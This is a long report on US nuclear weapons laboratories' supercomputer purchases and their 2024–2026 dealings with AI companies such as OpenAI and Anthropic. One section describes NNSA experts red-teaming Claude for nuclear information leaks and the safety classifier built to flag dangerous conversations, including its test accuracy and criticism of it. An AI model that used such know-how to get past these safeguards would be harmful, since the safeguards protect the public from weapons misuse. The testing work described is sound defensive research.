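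However, Congress was voting on particular warheads. By the time it considered RRW or the W93, it had already paid for the computers and software to support maintenance, and nobody had to ask again whether they should be used for design. The laboratories had kept the people and built the tools to do what the 1996 promise ruled out, so the promise depended entirely on policy, and a later government could reverse it by changing that policy.

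The computer companies had no visible part in this. RRW's project group included members from the laboratories, the Navy, the Air Force, other defense offices and one company, Lockheed Martin Space Systems, but no computer maker. IBM and Cray sold their machines to the government, whose own staff ran the classified weapons programs on them, so a supplier would not normally have known whether a calculation concerned an old warhead or a new one. Nothing public indicates that IBM's contract for White limited Livermore to maintaining old warheads. A company that disliked the work could have refused to bid on the next machine. Intel did leave the business, but for commercial reasons.

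## Exascale computers and the laboratories' shrinking bargaining power

In 2011 the Department of Energy asked companies how they would build an exascale computer by 2019 or 2020. Such a machine could reach a million teraflops (an exaflops). The department was not sure that the companies would develop the right parts in time. Chips were no longer improving at the old pace, and the companies' other customers might not want what the laboratories needed. So the department began paying for research years before it ordered a machine.

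### Research contracts before purchase orders

NNSA ran the first program, FastForward, with the department's Office of Science, which pays for civilian research. Quinn (2012), of Livermore, explained the reasons for FastForward to the department's scientific computing advisers. Memory was falling behind processors, so the laboratories might soon have to buy nine or ten times as much hardware to run their software two or three times as fast. Electricity for a $180 million computer might cost $150 million.

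The laboratories asked for proposals on March 30, 2012 and signed contracts by June 29. Intel received $19.0 million, AMD $12.6 million, NVIDIA $12.4 million, IBM $10.5 million and Whamcloud, the Lustre start-up, $8.0 million. By the time Quinn spoke in mid-August, Intel had bought Whamcloud, bringing its share to 43 percent of the $62.4 million total.

According to Quinn's slides, companies had reason to pursue awards of less than $20 million because research money is scarce even in large companies and because the supercomputer market gives early signs of where the wider market is heading. But the slides gave no real answer to why the laboratories should expect to be able to buy the results, and described this as a problem that "needs to be worked". The gap was serious because a company could finish its research, learn a great deal from it and never sell the technology.

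DesignForward later paid five companies $25.4 million for work on networks, according to Berkeley Lab's *$25.4 Million for Exascale Supercomputer Interconnect Design* (2013). In a second round of FastForward, AMD alone received more than $32 million, according to Guru3D's *AMD awarded $32 million for extreme scale high performance computing research*.

In June 2017 the department announced $258 million over three years for AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA, an average of about $14 million a year per company. It called the program PathForward, reusing the name of the ASCI program that had helped pay for Lustre. The companies had to pay at least 40 percent of the research costs, which brought the total to at least $430 million (Feldman, 2017, *DOE Shells Out $258 Million to Six Vendors to Develop Exascale Hardware*). Sharing the costs meant that each public dollar supported more research,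 but it also gave the companies good reason to choose research that their other customers would pay for too.

### What the money changed at AMD

AMD took part in all of these programs. In *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey*, its engineers (Loh, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) write that they used the money to work toward putting ordinary processors, graphics processors and fast memory into one package. Graphics processors do many similar calculations at once, which suits both physics simulations and AI.

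The department's requirements set tight limits on the design:

1. Each package in AMD's 2012 plan would have a peak speed of 12 teraflops, so an exaflops would take at least 83,334 of them.
2. No computer reaches its full peak speed on real work, so the machine would probably need more than 100,000.
3. The department wanted the whole computer to use no more than 20 megawatts, which left at most 200 watts for each package.

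AMD revised the design three times by 2018. One change came from working with the laboratories' programmers. AMD had planned to add a large, slower memory alongside the fast one, and asked the programmers to identify the data their programs used most, which would stay in the fast memory. They often chose badly, because the most heavily used data is usually already in the processor's small cache and seldom has to be fetched from either memory. AMD dropped the slower memory, partly for this reason and partly because it doubted that the technology would be commercially viable in time.

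The laboratories had influence beyond their own machines. AMD studied hardware failures on the laboratories' computers and used the findings to help improve error correction in an industry standard for fast memory. It also developed graphics processors without the circuits for drawing pictures, and now sells them for science and machine learning. Other ideas, such as doing calculations inside the memory, were not ready in time.

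AMD's engineers had good reason to praise a customer that had paid for their research, but they are open about the failures. AMD was selling a chip that combined both kinds of processor in 2011, before it received any FastForward money, so the public money probably changed details and priorities more than the company's general direction.

The first result was Frontier, a civilian computer at Oak Ridge, which passed one exaflops on the Linpack benchmark in June 2022. It was at least a year and a half late, but it used 19.2 megawatts per exaflops, just under the department's limit.

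### Sierra and El Capitan

Livermore's main computer at the time was Sierra, which it had bought from IBM and NVIDIA and which entered service in 2018. Both companies had held FastForward contracts, IBM for memory and NVIDIA for processors. In August 2019 Sierra was the second-fastest computer in the world, according to Oak Ridge Today.

That month NNSA and Livermore signed a $600 million contract with Cray for an exascale computer called El Capitan. It would have a peak speed of more than 1.5 exaflops, about ten times Sierra's, and arrive in late 2022, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE/NNSA, Lab announce partnership with Cray to develop NNSA's first exascale supercomputer*.

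El Capitan reached first place in the TOP500 in November 2024 with 1.742 exaflops on Linpack (NNSA, 2024). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) gives its peak speed as 2.79 exaflops, 86 percent more than promised in the contract announcement. Livermore waited about two years longer than planned for the machine. The price was still $600 million, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025).

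El Capitan cost $600 million, or about $344 per teraflops on Linpack. BlueGene/L had cost about $214,000 per teraflops in 2005, so the price fell by a factor of about 620 in 19 years, or by half about every two years. The laboratories could lose influence over their suppliers and still get much better value, because progress across the industry made computing cheaper. But Livermore also had to spend ten times as much on El Capitan as on BlueGene/L.

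Livermore says El Capitan's tasks include maintaining the aging stockpile and working on the W87-1 and W93 warheads. The laboratory also plans to use AI on the machine to discover materials and improve designs.

### Whose chip is it?

With El Capitan's chip, the MI300A, AMD finally put its whole idea into one package. The chip has three pieces of silicon with ordinary processors and six with graphics processors, all sharing the same memory. El Capitan's programmers therefore don't have to copy data to the accelerators and back, as Roadrunner's did. In one test, a fluid-dynamics program ran 2.75 times as fast on the MI300A as on AMD's previous accelerator.

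However, AMD was no longer designing mainly for the laboratories. Smith, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision*, write that demand for machine learning products steered the company's plans for its second generation of exascale chips. Their figures show what each of the chip's basic computing units can do in one clock cycle:

| Type of calculation | Frontier's accelerator | El Capitan's MI300A |
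|---|---|---|
| 64-bit numbers, ordinary | 128 | 128 |
| 64-bit numbers, matrix | 256 | 256 |
| 16-bit numbers, matrix | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 8-bit whole numbers, matrix | 1,024 | 4,096 |

Physics simulations generally need the precision of 64-bit numbers, while AI models can use much shorter ones. AMD doubled or quadrupled the rates that matter most for AI and did not change the 64-bit rates. The MI300A as a whole is still faster than its predecessor at 64-bit work, so Livermore benefited, but less than AI customers did.

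AMD also sold a version of the MI300A as an AI chip, the MI300X, which had more memory and two more pieces containing graphics processors in place of the three containing ordinary processors. When the department planned its exascale research, it wanted to avoid paying for technology that mainly helped markets that had not contributed. It is hard to say whether that happened here, because commercial customers had also paid for some of what Livermore needed. AMD could not have built the MI300A in time for Frontier because its methods for stacking chips were not ready, and it improved them on products for desktop computers and servers.

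### From five suppliers to one

By the time El Capitan was running, Cray belonged to HPE. So did what remained of two other companies that had built ASCI machines.

| Company | Machine for the weapons laboratories | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | ASCI Red | Closed its supercomputer division, still sells chips |
| SGI | Blue Mountain | Became part of HPE |
| Compaq | ASCI Q | Became part of HP, whose server business passed to HPE |
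| IBM | Blue Pacific to Sierra | Largely left the market |
| Cray | Red Storm | Became part of HPE |

ASCI's managers had used competing suppliers so that at least one large computer would generally be available. HPE, however, built all of the country's first three exascale computers. If it changed its plans as Compaq did with Alpha, the laboratories could not turn to another American company with recent experience building machines this large.

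The greater competition among chip designers protects the laboratories less than it seems to, because the American exascale computers all depend on factories in Taiwan. If those factories stopped production, a laboratory could not solve the problem by switching from AMD to NVIDIA.

### The National Academies' warning

In *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a National Academies committee of outside experts examined NNSA's position. The committee called joint hardware design by companies and laboratories only "a modest success to date", a less favorable assessment than AMD's, and concluded that "business-as-usual will not be adequate".

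The committee's chapter *Disruptions to the Computing Technology Ecosystem for Stockpile Stewardship* explains that NNSA buys a leading computer only every five or six years, while the large cloud companies buy hardware continually and spend far more. These companies also design chips for their own data centers and don't sell them to anyone else. The committee thought it possible that no company would take the financial risk of building NNSA's next machine.

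It also doubted that AI hardware would suit weapons programs. According to Los Alamos, arithmetic on 64-bit numbers made up 2 to 26 percent of the operations in five test cases. The programs spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. When Los Alamos ran two of them unchanged on Intel processors with faster memory, they finished in about an eighth of the time.

These results show that the conflict with AI customers is less severe than the table of arithmetic rates suggests. Large language models also need fast memory, and the MI300A's memory can deliver data 70 percent faster than its predecessor's. A laboratory can benefit from this even if it has no use for 8-bit arithmetic, but it depends on AI customers continuing to want fast memory.

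The committee described four ways to buy future computers:

- **Keep the present system.** NNSA would work more closely with the few remaining suppliers, but might receive one bid or none.
- **Assemble computers itself.** Sandia did part of this with Red Storm. The laboratories would need many more hardware engineers, who are hard to hire.
- **Work with cloud companies.** They already design hardware and assemble huge systems, but might not care about such a small market. NNSA would need a private installation for its secret work.
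- **Use defense contractors.** They would probably charge for their costs plus a profit, as they do for military equipment. This would be much more expensive, because they would have no commercial customers to share the development costs.

The committee wanted NNSA to combine approaches, adopting AI hardware wherever it could while developing special parts for the calculations that such hardware does badly. It criticized fixed-price contracts for products that do not exist yet because they put too much risk on both sides, and it wanted future partnerships to pay companies better. NNSA would have to be a "collaborative partner rather than the procurement driver" in the market for AI hardware.

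This advice would reverse much of what the laboratories had gained in earlier negotiations. Sandia made Intel keep delivering hardware until ASCI Red met its specifications, and Livermore negotiated Purple's price down by more than a third. A supplier with better customers elsewhere has little reason to accept such terms. The laboratories supplied much of the committee's evidence about their programs, and the committee's call for more money and staff suited them, but its point about the market does not depend on their evidence.

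### Since 2023

The committee's worst case has not happened so far. In October 2025 the department announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two computers at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. The companies will provide the machines and the department will host them, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD* (2025).

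Discovery, due in 2028, will use the MI430, a version of AMD's MI400 line of AI chips with added features for traditional supercomputing. AMD is therefore still willing to adapt a product for scientific work, but this time it started with an AI chip. It had made the MI300X by altering the chip it designed for El Capitan.

HPE is also designing Discovery, with AMD and Oak Ridge, so the deal does not reduce the dependence on one builder. Both computers are for a civilian laboratory, and the terms may not suit a weapons laboratory, because a company can more easily own or share a machine that holds no secrets.

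### One day of Amazon's spending

Amazon expects to make about $220 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is about $603 million a day, slightly more than the price of El Capitan.

| Public spending | Amount | Share of Amazon's 2026 plan | Time Amazon would take to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward, 2012 | $62.4 million | 0.03% | 2.5 hours |
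| PathForward, 2017 | $258 million | 0.12% | 10 hours |
| El Capitan | $600 million | 0.27% | 1 day |
| ASCI through 2004, as estimated in 1999 | $5.2 billion | 2.4% | 9 days |

The five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX) plan to spend up to $828 billion combined, and El Capitan's price is 0.07 percent of that.

The comparison is rough. It ignores inflation and sets a 2019 contract against a 2026 budget. Amazon's total also includes buildings and other equipment, and some of its chips are its own designs, so not all of the money goes to companies that supply the laboratories. The comparison is also between two customers, whereas dividing Red Storm's price by Cray's revenue showed how much one supplier needed the order. But correcting for these problems would not come close to eliminating a difference of several hundredfold. If AMD or HPE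 has to choose between a feature for Livermore and one for the largest AI customers, the size of the orders gives it a clear reason to choose the AI customers.

### What the laboratories still offer

Companies work with the laboratories for technical knowledge as well as money. Loh and colleagues say that frequent contact with the department's scientists taught AMD how its parts would work inside a whole machine. The laboratories also gave AMD small programs that behaved like their real ones, so engineers could test designs against problems that commercial benchmarks do not cover.

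This kind of expertise is still valuable, but it is less rare than it was. Commercial data centers are now larger than the department's, so cloud companies also find faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together. The National Academies' committee thought hiring was perhaps the laboratories' most serious problem, because the computing industry offers higher pay and more resources. If the best engineers leave for the laboratories' suppliers, the suppliers will need the laboratories' advice less.

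Companies still gain some prestige from building the laboratories' computers. The chief executives of HPE and AMD attended El Capitan's dedication at Livermore in January 2025. A record-breaking computer probably helped AMD more than it would have helped NVIDIA, whose graphics chips already dominated the top of the market. Cray was in a similar position to AMD when it built Red Storm. The laboratories seem to have the most influence over companies that need to prove themselves, and they can look for such companies, but they cannot count on keeping that influence once a company has succeeded.

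The government can also invoke national security priorities, a power no commercial customer has. The department did so during the chip shortage that began in the pandemic, to make sure it got parts for its exascale computers. This power can get a laboratory an existing product ahead of other customers, but it cannot easily make a company design a new one well.

The market may also change. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article spent more on investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, and worries about this helped cause a sharp fall in technology shares at the end of October. If AI companies cut their orders, chip makers would value a steady government customer more. Sandia had its greatest influence over Cray when Cray had few other orders. But Cray nearly ran out of money in that period, and a slump in AI spending would also reduce the kind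 of commercial research that made El Capitan's chip possible.

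## Frontier AI companies at the weapons laboratories, 2024 to 2026

As the laboratories lost influence over chip design, they also became customers of AI companies. By the end of 2025, an OpenAI model was running on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, and about 10,000 people at Livermore could use Anthropic's Claude. An AI company can replace its model every few months and may care a great deal about how people use it, whereas a supercomputer changes little after delivery and its maker rarely knows what it calculates.

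### OpenAI's model on Venado

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced its agreement with the laboratories in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). OpenAI would put o1 or a related "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, a computer at Los Alamos, for scientists from all three weapons laboratories to share. HPE had built Venado in 2024 with 2,560 NVIDIA chips suited to AI.

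Most of the uses listed in the announcement are civilian, such as basic science, medicine and energy. OpenAI described the laboratories' nuclear work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. For that work it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say who would do the review or whether the company could veto a use. The announcement gives no price or end date, and does not say whether the laboratories would get newer models.

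In May 2025, OpenAI's representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026). The briefcases held the weights of the o3 model, which are the numbers it learned in training and uses to produce its answers. Los Alamos needed its own copy of the model because the laboratory's computers have no connection to the internet.

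Venado moved to a classified network that year. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running there and listed plutonium aging and safeguards against biological threats among the planned research topics. Keating writes that the chatbot now has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data, which may be an overstatement. Gary Grider, the laboratory's computing director, showed him tapes of nuclear data that Los Alamos keeps off any accessible network, and a program on a classified network cannot necessarily read everything there.

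The language model is also separate from the weapons simulations, though both can run on the same computer. When Grider said that scientists can give a simulated weapon a defect and "blow it up 1000 different ways", he was describing physics programs of the kind ASCI paid for. A model such as o3 might help a scientist write one of these programs or decide which cases to run, but the program still has to calculate the explosion.

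Keating gives Venado's speed as about 10 exaflops, more than three times El Capitan's peak, yet says Venado was only the 22nd most powerful computer in the world. The 10 exaflops must refer to the lower-precision arithmetic that AI models use, because the ranking is based on 64-bit arithmetic.

Venado's move to a classified network cut off a number of research projects, Keating reports. Scientists at the University of California, the University of Michigan and other universities had been able to use the machine, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Sandia could switch Red Storm back and forth between classified and unclassified work, but Los Alamos moved all of Venado, which it says was always the plan. In 2025 Los Alamos expected to have another AI machine for open science in 2026. If that was the computer now called Vision, it is at least a year late.

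Demand for the model at Los Alamos was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," Grider told Keating.

### Anthropic's work with the NNSA and Livermore

Anthropic first worked with the NNSA on the risk that its model might help someone build a nuclear weapon. In April 2024 the agency's experts began "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make it misbehave. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The secrecy made sense because an expert's question can itself reveal weapons information. The pilot program was to run until February 2025 and include a newer version of Claude.

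Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes how they did it:

1. The NNSA put together a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous.
2. The developers generated more than 300 artificial prompts, so that they would not have to use real people's conversations.
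3. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly, and helped to improve it.

In preliminary tests on 300 prompts, the classifier was right 96 percent of the time, which means it made about 12 mistakes. The 96 percent figure does not separate missed dangers from false alarms. The test was also too small to measure a low rate of false alarms precisely, which matters because nearly all real conversations are harmless. Anthropic has since used the classifier on real conversations with Claude and says early results are good.

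Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a fair point about secrets, but a model might also help someone by collecting and explaining public information, and the classifier could catch that kind of conversation. Outsiders can't easily settle the argument, because the evidence about what would help a bomb maker is classified.

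The classifier is an unusual case of spillover, because the weapons program contributed knowledge of what a commercial product should block. No AI company could have bought that knowledge elsewhere. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that competitors could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

Livermore's agreement with Anthropic is a more ordinary purchase. In July 2025 the laboratory extended Claude for Enterprise, a subscription for large organizations, to its whole staff. Anthropic lists nuclear deterrence among the fields of research it would support, along with energy and materials science. Customers normally use such a subscription over the internet, and the model runs on computers they do not control. Anthropic can therefore change the model or cut off access remotely, which OpenAI cannot do with a copy inside Los Alamos.

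### The Genesis Mission

In late 2025 the Trump administration began the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI and supercomputers to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), published on December 18, gave the mission's purposes as scientific discovery, national security and energy. The organizations with agreements include Anthropic, OpenAI, AMD and Amazon's cloud business.

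These agreements are memorandums of understanding. According to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025), some of the organizations already had projects with the department, while others had only expressed interest. FedScoop reported that Radical AI, a New York company with no active project, negotiated its own wording, so the terms are not all the same. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) says its memorandum covers sharing information and coordinating activities, and leaves specific projects to later agreements. Anthropic likewise writes of "potential future arrangements".

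At this stage the memorandums were more like the 1994 Santa Fe workshop, where companies first heard about ASCI, than the contracts that followed. The number of memorandums is therefore a poor measure of how much the laboratories depend on AI companies.

Reports of the program's budget differ. Keating describes a $320 million initiative, while Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, describes a $5 billion one. The figures may cover different periods or kinds of work. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

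The weapons laboratories also use the Genesis name for work closer to their main job. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes Aires Tide as an early example of the Genesis Mission in practice. Aires Tide is a joint project of the three laboratories and the Kansas City National Security Campus that covers design, manufacturing and flight testing. Such work fits the program's announced purposes, which included national security.

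But the laboratories now want much more from AI than OpenAI described in January 2025. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, suggested to Keating that AI could help find safer explosives and make weapon components cheaper to manufacture. In an August fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), Los Alamos National Laboratory proposes to build its own frontier-class models from data that include its records of weapons tests. It wants to speed up "all aspects of the weapons design, experiment, and production phases".

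The fact sheet is a request for support and does not show that anyone has used o3 to design a warhead. Still, the laboratory now openly names weapons design as a purpose of AI, whereas officials in the 1990s mentioned weapons design mainly in internal documents about ASCI.

### Mission and Vision

The two computers planned for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, are much closer to the original program. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Mission is for national security work and is the fifth large system of its type in Advanced Simulation and Computing, as ASCI is now called. Vision is for unclassified research. HPE will build both with NVIDIA's chips. According to HPE (2025), they are part of a $370 million investment by the department, so together they should cost less than two-thirds as much as El Capitan.

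Los Alamos influenced the design of NVIDIA's new Vera processor, which both computers will use. Its engineers analyzed how their programs used a computer, compared design alternatives with NVIDIA's engineers and assessed chips before production. They focused on moving data from memory to each processor core faster and on programs that access memory irregularly. The National Academies' committee had identified slow access to memory as a main weakness of ordinary hardware for weapons programs, so this was a sensible use of the laboratory's limited influence.

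Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) gives the expected results:

| Part | Compared with | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Vera processor, performance | Crossroads, a current Los Alamos computer | over 3 times |
| Vera processor, memory per core | Crossroads | over 4 times |
| Rubin graphics processor, AI performance | Venado's graphics processors | over 12 times |

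These figures are design goals, and the AI figure comes from a different comparison than the other two. They suggest that the laboratory can still get improvements for its older kinds of program, even from a company that earns most of its money from AI.

The laboratory will also be able to test the hardware before the main delivery. The first Vera server was due at Los Alamos in the summer of 2026, and a smaller system called Starlight later in the year. NNSA (2026) expects both computers to be fully running in 2027 and 2028. Keating's article gives their start date as the summer of 2026, perhaps because the first test hardware was due then.

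NVIDIA will supply Mission's processors, graphics chips and the network that connects them. It also employs Slurm's main developers. In ASCI's early years, a laboratory could switch to another company's processor and keep the same network or software. NVIDIA's parts probably work better together, but Los Alamos would find it harder to replace just one of them. Livermore's El Capitan uses AMD's chips, so the three laboratories together still have two main suppliers.

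### Three kinds of purchase

In its executive order on the Genesis Mission, the White House called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Lang told Keating that he thought it was a mistake to treat AI as a weapon or its development as an arms race, though he admired how the Manhattan Project gave scientists from many fields a common goal.

Of three possible precedents for dealing with AI companies, ASCI is the closest, because its suppliers had many other customers and the laboratories depended on those suppliers' plans for future products. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide, because the government was the only customer for the bomb and controlled the whole program. Keating begins with a better comparison than that, the commercial IBM punch-card machines that Los Alamos tested against human calculators in 1943.

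One large difference from ASCI is that OpenAI had developed o3 for its own market before bringing it to Los Alamos, whereas ASCI's managers asked companies for computers bigger than any commercial customer wanted. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at the laboratory, said that "for the very first time" on a really big scale, "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". He was speaking of AI in general, and the purchase of Mission shows that the laboratories still have some influence over hardware.

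| | ASCI computers | OpenAI's model on Venado | Mission and Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory gets | A computer | A copy of a model's weights | Two computers |
| Specification | Speed, memory and other targets | "o1 or another o-series model" | Performance goals for new chips |
| Tests | Acceptance tests, often tied to payment | None announced | Test hardware from 2026 |
| Influence on design | From slight (Q) to large (Red Storm) | Feedback from scientists | Joint work with NVIDIA and HPE |
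| Supplier's say over use | None made public | Review of nuclear uses promised | None made public |
| Time to change supplier | Years | Probably months | Years |

Acceptance tests gave the laboratories much of their power under ASCI. Livermore refused to accept White until IBM had repaired it, and Los Alamos found the hidden fault in Q because its scientists had calculated how fast their program should run. No comparable calculation can predict how often a language model should answer questions about plutonium correctly.

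Scientists could instead ask a model questions whose answers they already know, perhaps using the archive of nuclear tests. This would expose a bad model, but a good score would not guarantee correct answers to new questions. Skeptics had the same objection to simulation programs that scientists had adjusted to match old tests. When a simulation's result looks wrong, however, the staff can inspect its equations, whereas a model's weights give them no such explanation. Scientists would also have to repeat the questions for every new version of the model.

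At an event across nine of the department's laboratories, more than 1,000 scientists tested OpenAI's models on problems from their own fields, judged the answers and gave the company feedback for future versions. This must have been useful to both sides, but it gave the scientists much less power than the acceptance tests that IBM had to pass to get paid, because OpenAI was free to ignore the feedback.

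Under ASCI, the laboratories also wrote their own weapons software, which protected them when a supplier left. AI might weaken that protection. Grider told Keating, "I hope to hell we can get out of the code business." The laboratories have much to gain if he means that scientists will spend less time on routine programming. But Sandia could finish Red Storm and Los Alamos could repair Q because their own specialists knew the details of such systems.

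Earl Lawrence, another scientist in the laboratory's AI office, acknowledged that AI can now do the routine research through which young scientists learned their craft, and said that the laboratories must be deliberate about how they train the next generation. If a laboratory lets this training lapse, it will have fewer people who can notice when a model is wrong.

### When a supplier can say no

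A computer runs whatever program its owner loads, but an AI company can limit how its model is used, both by contract and by training the model to refuse certain requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) found that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

The weapons laboratories may have a similar difficulty. A warhead scientist has legitimate reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from anyone else, and the NNSA has helped Anthropic build a system to flag such conversations. A laboratory might need a version of the model with different safeguards. Only the company can supply that version, unless the laboratory has the weights and the right to modify them.

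The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies are the best public evidence of what such contracts can contain. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four contracts provide for the Pentagon and the company to exchange data. The Intercept, which published the article, had to sue to get the documents, and the government blacked out much of the text.

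The Energy Department is not part of these contracts, and its own may differ. But the Pentagon gave few details when it announced the deals, whereas the Energy Department announced the price, processor count and planned speed of most ASCI computers.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic demanded assurances that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use and set a deadline. PBS reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demand.

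On February 27, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the Pentagon's contractors to end all business with it. He gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The Pentagon confirmed on March 5 that the designation, which Fortune (2026) called unprecedented, had taken effect.

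Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes Hegseth's explanation to Congress that Anthropic's restrictions on use created risks to national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The first claim has some force, since a military commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do. The second is much weaker, because the Pentagon had similar contracts with three other AI companies and could have let Anthropic's lapse and given the work to the others. The government usually reserves the supply-chain risk designation for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

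Livermore had no part in the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Trump's order went well beyond the Pentagon and threatened the laboratory's access to Claude, which it had bought for its whole staff. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore among the places where Claude was in use. The order alone does not establish that Livermore's scientists lost access to Claude, or for how long. Courts can suspend such orders, but a laboratory has to prepare for the loss before they rule.

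The government was far more patient with IBM than with Anthropic. IBM kept its work at Livermore after its subsidiary's illegal sales to Russia, while Anthropic lost much of its federal business in 2026 over two restrictions on the use of its models. Politics explains some of the difference, since Trump attacked Anthropic as "Leftwing", but Anthropic was also easier to replace. Livermore had few alternatives to IBM, whereas several companies sold models that could do much of Claude's work.

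How quickly a laboratory could switch models depends on how it uses them. Someone who asks Claude to summarize a report can ask another company's model the next day. Replacing a model on a classified computer takes longer. About seven months passed between OpenAI's announcement in January 2025 and the laboratory's report that o3 was running on the classified network. A second company might need less time because the laboratory has done this once, but Hegseth's six months would leave little room for delay. Seven months is still short compared with the 21 months it took to choose a supplier for ASCI Q.

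Those periods do not include the time needed to check the new model's work. Scientists who have built a model into their regular procedures will want to know whether its replacement makes different mistakes. The Genesis Mission's products are supposed to be "architecture-agnostic", which should help a laboratory move them between kinds of hardware but does not ensure that two companies' models will give the same answers.

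The break also put at risk Anthropic's joint nuclear safety work with the NNSA. The company can keep running its classifier without the agency, but it relied on the agency's experts to identify dangerous conversations and would need them again as models improve.

### Nineteen days without two models

Later that year the government interfered with access to AI models more broadly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. These were most likely the two models withdrawn. Anthropic may have withdrawn them for everyone because it could not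 easily check each user's nationality.

The export rules that IBM's subsidiary and SGI broke in the 1990s had no effect on a machine already installed at Livermore. An online model has users in the United States and abroad, so a rule aimed at foreigners can also cut off Americans. Even a rule that cut off only foreigners could affect the laboratories, which employ some foreign scientists in unclassified research.

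*What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, attributes the June order to fears about security. Nothing comparable to the Pentagon dispute lay behind it. A laboratory using the withdrawn models would have lost access to them for 19 days. That is a nuisance for most research and a serious problem only for work with a fixed deadline, or if nobody knows when the models will return.

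Similarly, the administration asked OpenAI that month to release GPT-5.6 in stages and wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The conservative-leaning FAI argued that an executive order from early June that nominally set up voluntary testing had in practice created a licensing system. The liberal Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Their agreement across political lines makes the charge more credible, although the order itself disclaims any licensing requirement.

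The system may help the weapons laboratories. Conner writes that the order seeks government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The NNSA could use that time to check them for dangerous nuclear knowledge, as it did with Claude in 2024. But the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in August and was still keeping it secret when Conner wrote in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

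The laboratories can protect themselves against the sudden withdrawal of a model by keeping a copy of its weights. The copy of o3 at Los Alamos does not need a connection to OpenAI, so it could keep working if the company took the model off the market, unless their agreement requires the laboratory to delete it. But the copy does not improve, and by June 2026, when the government was deciding who could use GPT-5.6, the weights OpenAI had brought to Los Alamos in briefcases were more than a year old.
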